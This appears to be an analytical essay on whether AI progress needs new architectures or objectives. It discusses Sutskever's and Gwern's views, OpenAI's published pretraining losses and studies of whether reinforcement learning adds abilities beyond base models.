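Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is how models learn from examples. In a November 2025 interview, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*). He divides the field's history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and then another age of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He predicted that making models 100 times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform what they can do. According to CTech, he expects the solution to come from a fundamental principle of machine learning that researchers haven't found yet.

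He doesn't say that this principle requires a new network, and Gwern suggests one way it might not. Under Gwern's proposal, developers would train networks far larger than their data seems to justify, using small, carefully filtered datasets and very high learning rates. The models would do badly for most of their training and memorise little, but would end up learning rules that hold much more widely. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be correct, and nobody has tested it at the several trillion parameters it needs.

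Gwern's reasons for doubting that the network is to blame are more substantial. Researchers have proposed learning rules modelled on the brain since 1949, and none has beaten the standard method for training artificial networks. Models also learn quickly in some narrow comparisons, such as when they pick up an unfamiliar language from a grammar book placed in the context. Gwern adds that different architectures have similar scaling exponents. The earlier comparison of LSTMs with transformers is an exception, so a better network could still make a large difference. But researchers have found few changes that large.

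### OpenAI's record of its own losses

In November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which gives direct evidence on whether prediction is still improving. It reports the loss of OpenAI's base models on text they hadn't trained on, a fixed sample from the company's own codebase.

The table converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the losses are in nats, the usual unit. The typical probability is the geometric mean, which equals *e* to the power of minus the loss. The last two rows use figures from Pachocki's post, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

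| Base model | Loss per token | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful chains of thought |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Abilities that OpenAI can't name in advance |

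Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year.

This is strong evidence against the view that pretraining has stopped working. That view was reasonable when Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, noted that GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the new figures as rare evidence from a company that normally doesn't publish such information.

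The figures don't show how close the models are to perfect prediction, because nobody has published an estimate of the floor for OpenAI's code. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in about five years. The decline has to slow before then, because programmers choose their own variable names and no model can predict every choice. The figures also cover only code, and the models may have improved faster on code than on prose. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises doubts about the tokenizer and the size of the test set. If OpenAI changed tokenizers between models without correcting for it, some of the change in loss per token could come from the new tokenizer.

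The figures also don't show whether the network changed. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and says that AI has contributed to the design of its latest models. OpenAI doesn't publish those designs. Several developers that do publish theirs have already replaced many of their attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, so an undisclosed model may not be a plain transformer. We therefore don't know enough to credit these results to either transformers or a new architecture.

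Pachocki is one of the strongest advocates of pretraining, but he expects the method to change. Free Press Journal reports that he thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession "as soon as 2027", because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. Sutskever predicted a return to research with bigger computers, and OpenAI's account of its own acceleration sounds similar. Pachocki and Sutskever disagree more about how much prediction can achieve than about whether it needs new ideas.

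### Why better answers don't show better prediction

Most of the impressive results come from models that developers have trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task rather than for matching what people write. Suppose 60% of the people who answer a question get it right with method A, 30% get it right with method B, and 10% get it wrong. A perfect predictor would give the three outcomes those same probabilities, and its average loss would be 1.30 bits. If it picked its answer at random with those probabilities, it would be right 90% of the time.

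Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers might change the probabilities to 95%, 4.9% and 0.1%. The model would then be right 99.9% of the time, but its loss on what people write would rise to 2.35 bits. The model would give too little probability to people's mistakes and to method B, which earns the same reward as method A. A developer who cared only about correct answers would still prefer this model to the original.

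Chains of thought also raise scores without improving the single-pass predictions that ordinary loss measures. In principle, a developer could use them for prediction too, by letting the model write a chain of thought before each token of someone else's document and scoring only its final probabilities. That might help the model predict results that the document states without showing the working, and it wouldn't need a new network. But writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning for every token predicted would take roughly 1,000 times as much computation, and most tokens wouldn't benefit.

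A model's abilities can improve a lot while its loss falls only slightly. Between 2022 and early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by less than 0.1, but its models went from fluent conversation to gold-medal mathematics. Mowshowitz concludes that most of the gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from training after pretraining. The small drop in loss could also have mattered a great deal if it happened on the right tokens.

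A better base model also doesn't guarantee a better product. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest named model in OpenAI's figures, "has the intelligence" but had become less useful in many ways. This is one experienced user's impression rather than a measurement.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Pachocki describes prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" of a base model. If he is right, pretraining limits what the finished model can do, and reinforcement learning only helps the model reach that limit. Otherwise, reinforcement learning could teach a model to do things well beyond what it learned by predicting text.

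Researchers test this by giving a model several attempts at each problem. A model's pass-at-k score is the percentage of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being solved within 256 attempts. The table shows how reinforcement learning could make a model look better with one attempt and worse with many.

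| Model | Success per attempt on problem A | Success per attempt on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

In this example, training made the model reliable at problem A but removed the rare approach that solved problem B.

Yang Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). On tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded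 that the training made correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). By that measure, the advantage from reinforcement learning remained even with many attempts.

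Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts they gave it. The starting model had already learned from another model's chains of thought, so it wasn't a pure base model.

The question also depends on how many attempts a model is allowed before we say it lacks an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a trivial sense a base model can already write any proof. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would need about 10^30 attempts to produce the proof once. If reinforcement learning raised the success rate on each step to 99%, the model would produce the proof in more than a third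 of its attempts. Nobody could have obtained the proof from the base model in practice, even if one could describe the training as drawing out a latent ability.

Reinforcement learning is not limited by human examples when a program can easily check success. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from any human games. Mathematics with automatic proof-checking and programming with tests are the most similar to these games. For most other work, such as running a company, feedback is slow and unclear, so what the model learned from text probably matters more.

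OpenAI's experience suggests that the base model matters even in mathematics. Free Press Journal reports that the company had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and began to get groundbreaking results after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But the upgrade may have improved later training too. A cleaner test would give two base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning, then keep training the weaker one to see whether it eventually caught up, which would mean the better base model had only saved training time, or levelled off below the other, which would mean the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

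### What would settle the disagreement

Carlini advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name in advance something specific that language models won't be able to do, and to change their mind if a model does it. He lists things that people have previously said models couldn't do, such as learning a task from a few examples or playing better chess than the games in the training data, and notes that models could already partly do several of them by March 2025. He also admits he still believes that something fundamental will get in the way, though he doesn't know what.

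A useful criterion has to distinguish between the changes that critics ask for. Poor performance on a new benchmark doesn't do this, as the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, because the cause might be the harness. For each change, the table gives one result that would support it and one that would count against it.

| Proposed change | What would show that it's needed | What would count against it |
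|---|---|---|
| A new network | An ability stalls despite more data, better training and long chains of thought, then improves with a different network given the same computation | The ability appears in a published transformer after more training |
| A new objective | A model trained only to predict stops improving at a task, while the same network improves when rewarded for success | Lower loss alone brings the ability, with nothing but prompting |
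| Learning after deployment | Over months of work, a model with fixed parameters and good notes stops improving, while one that updates its parameters keeps getting better | The two improve equally |
| More computation per answer | Scores rise steadily as the same model takes more steps | Extra steps stop helping well below the required level |

To test whether near-perfect prediction needs a new architecture, developers would have to run the kind of fair comparison described earlier with much larger models, and compare losses as well as benchmark scores. If the transformer's loss levelled off while the new architecture's kept falling, part of what now looks like randomness in human writing would turn out to be a weakness of transformers. The companies with enough computing power to run that comparison at the largest scale haven't published one.
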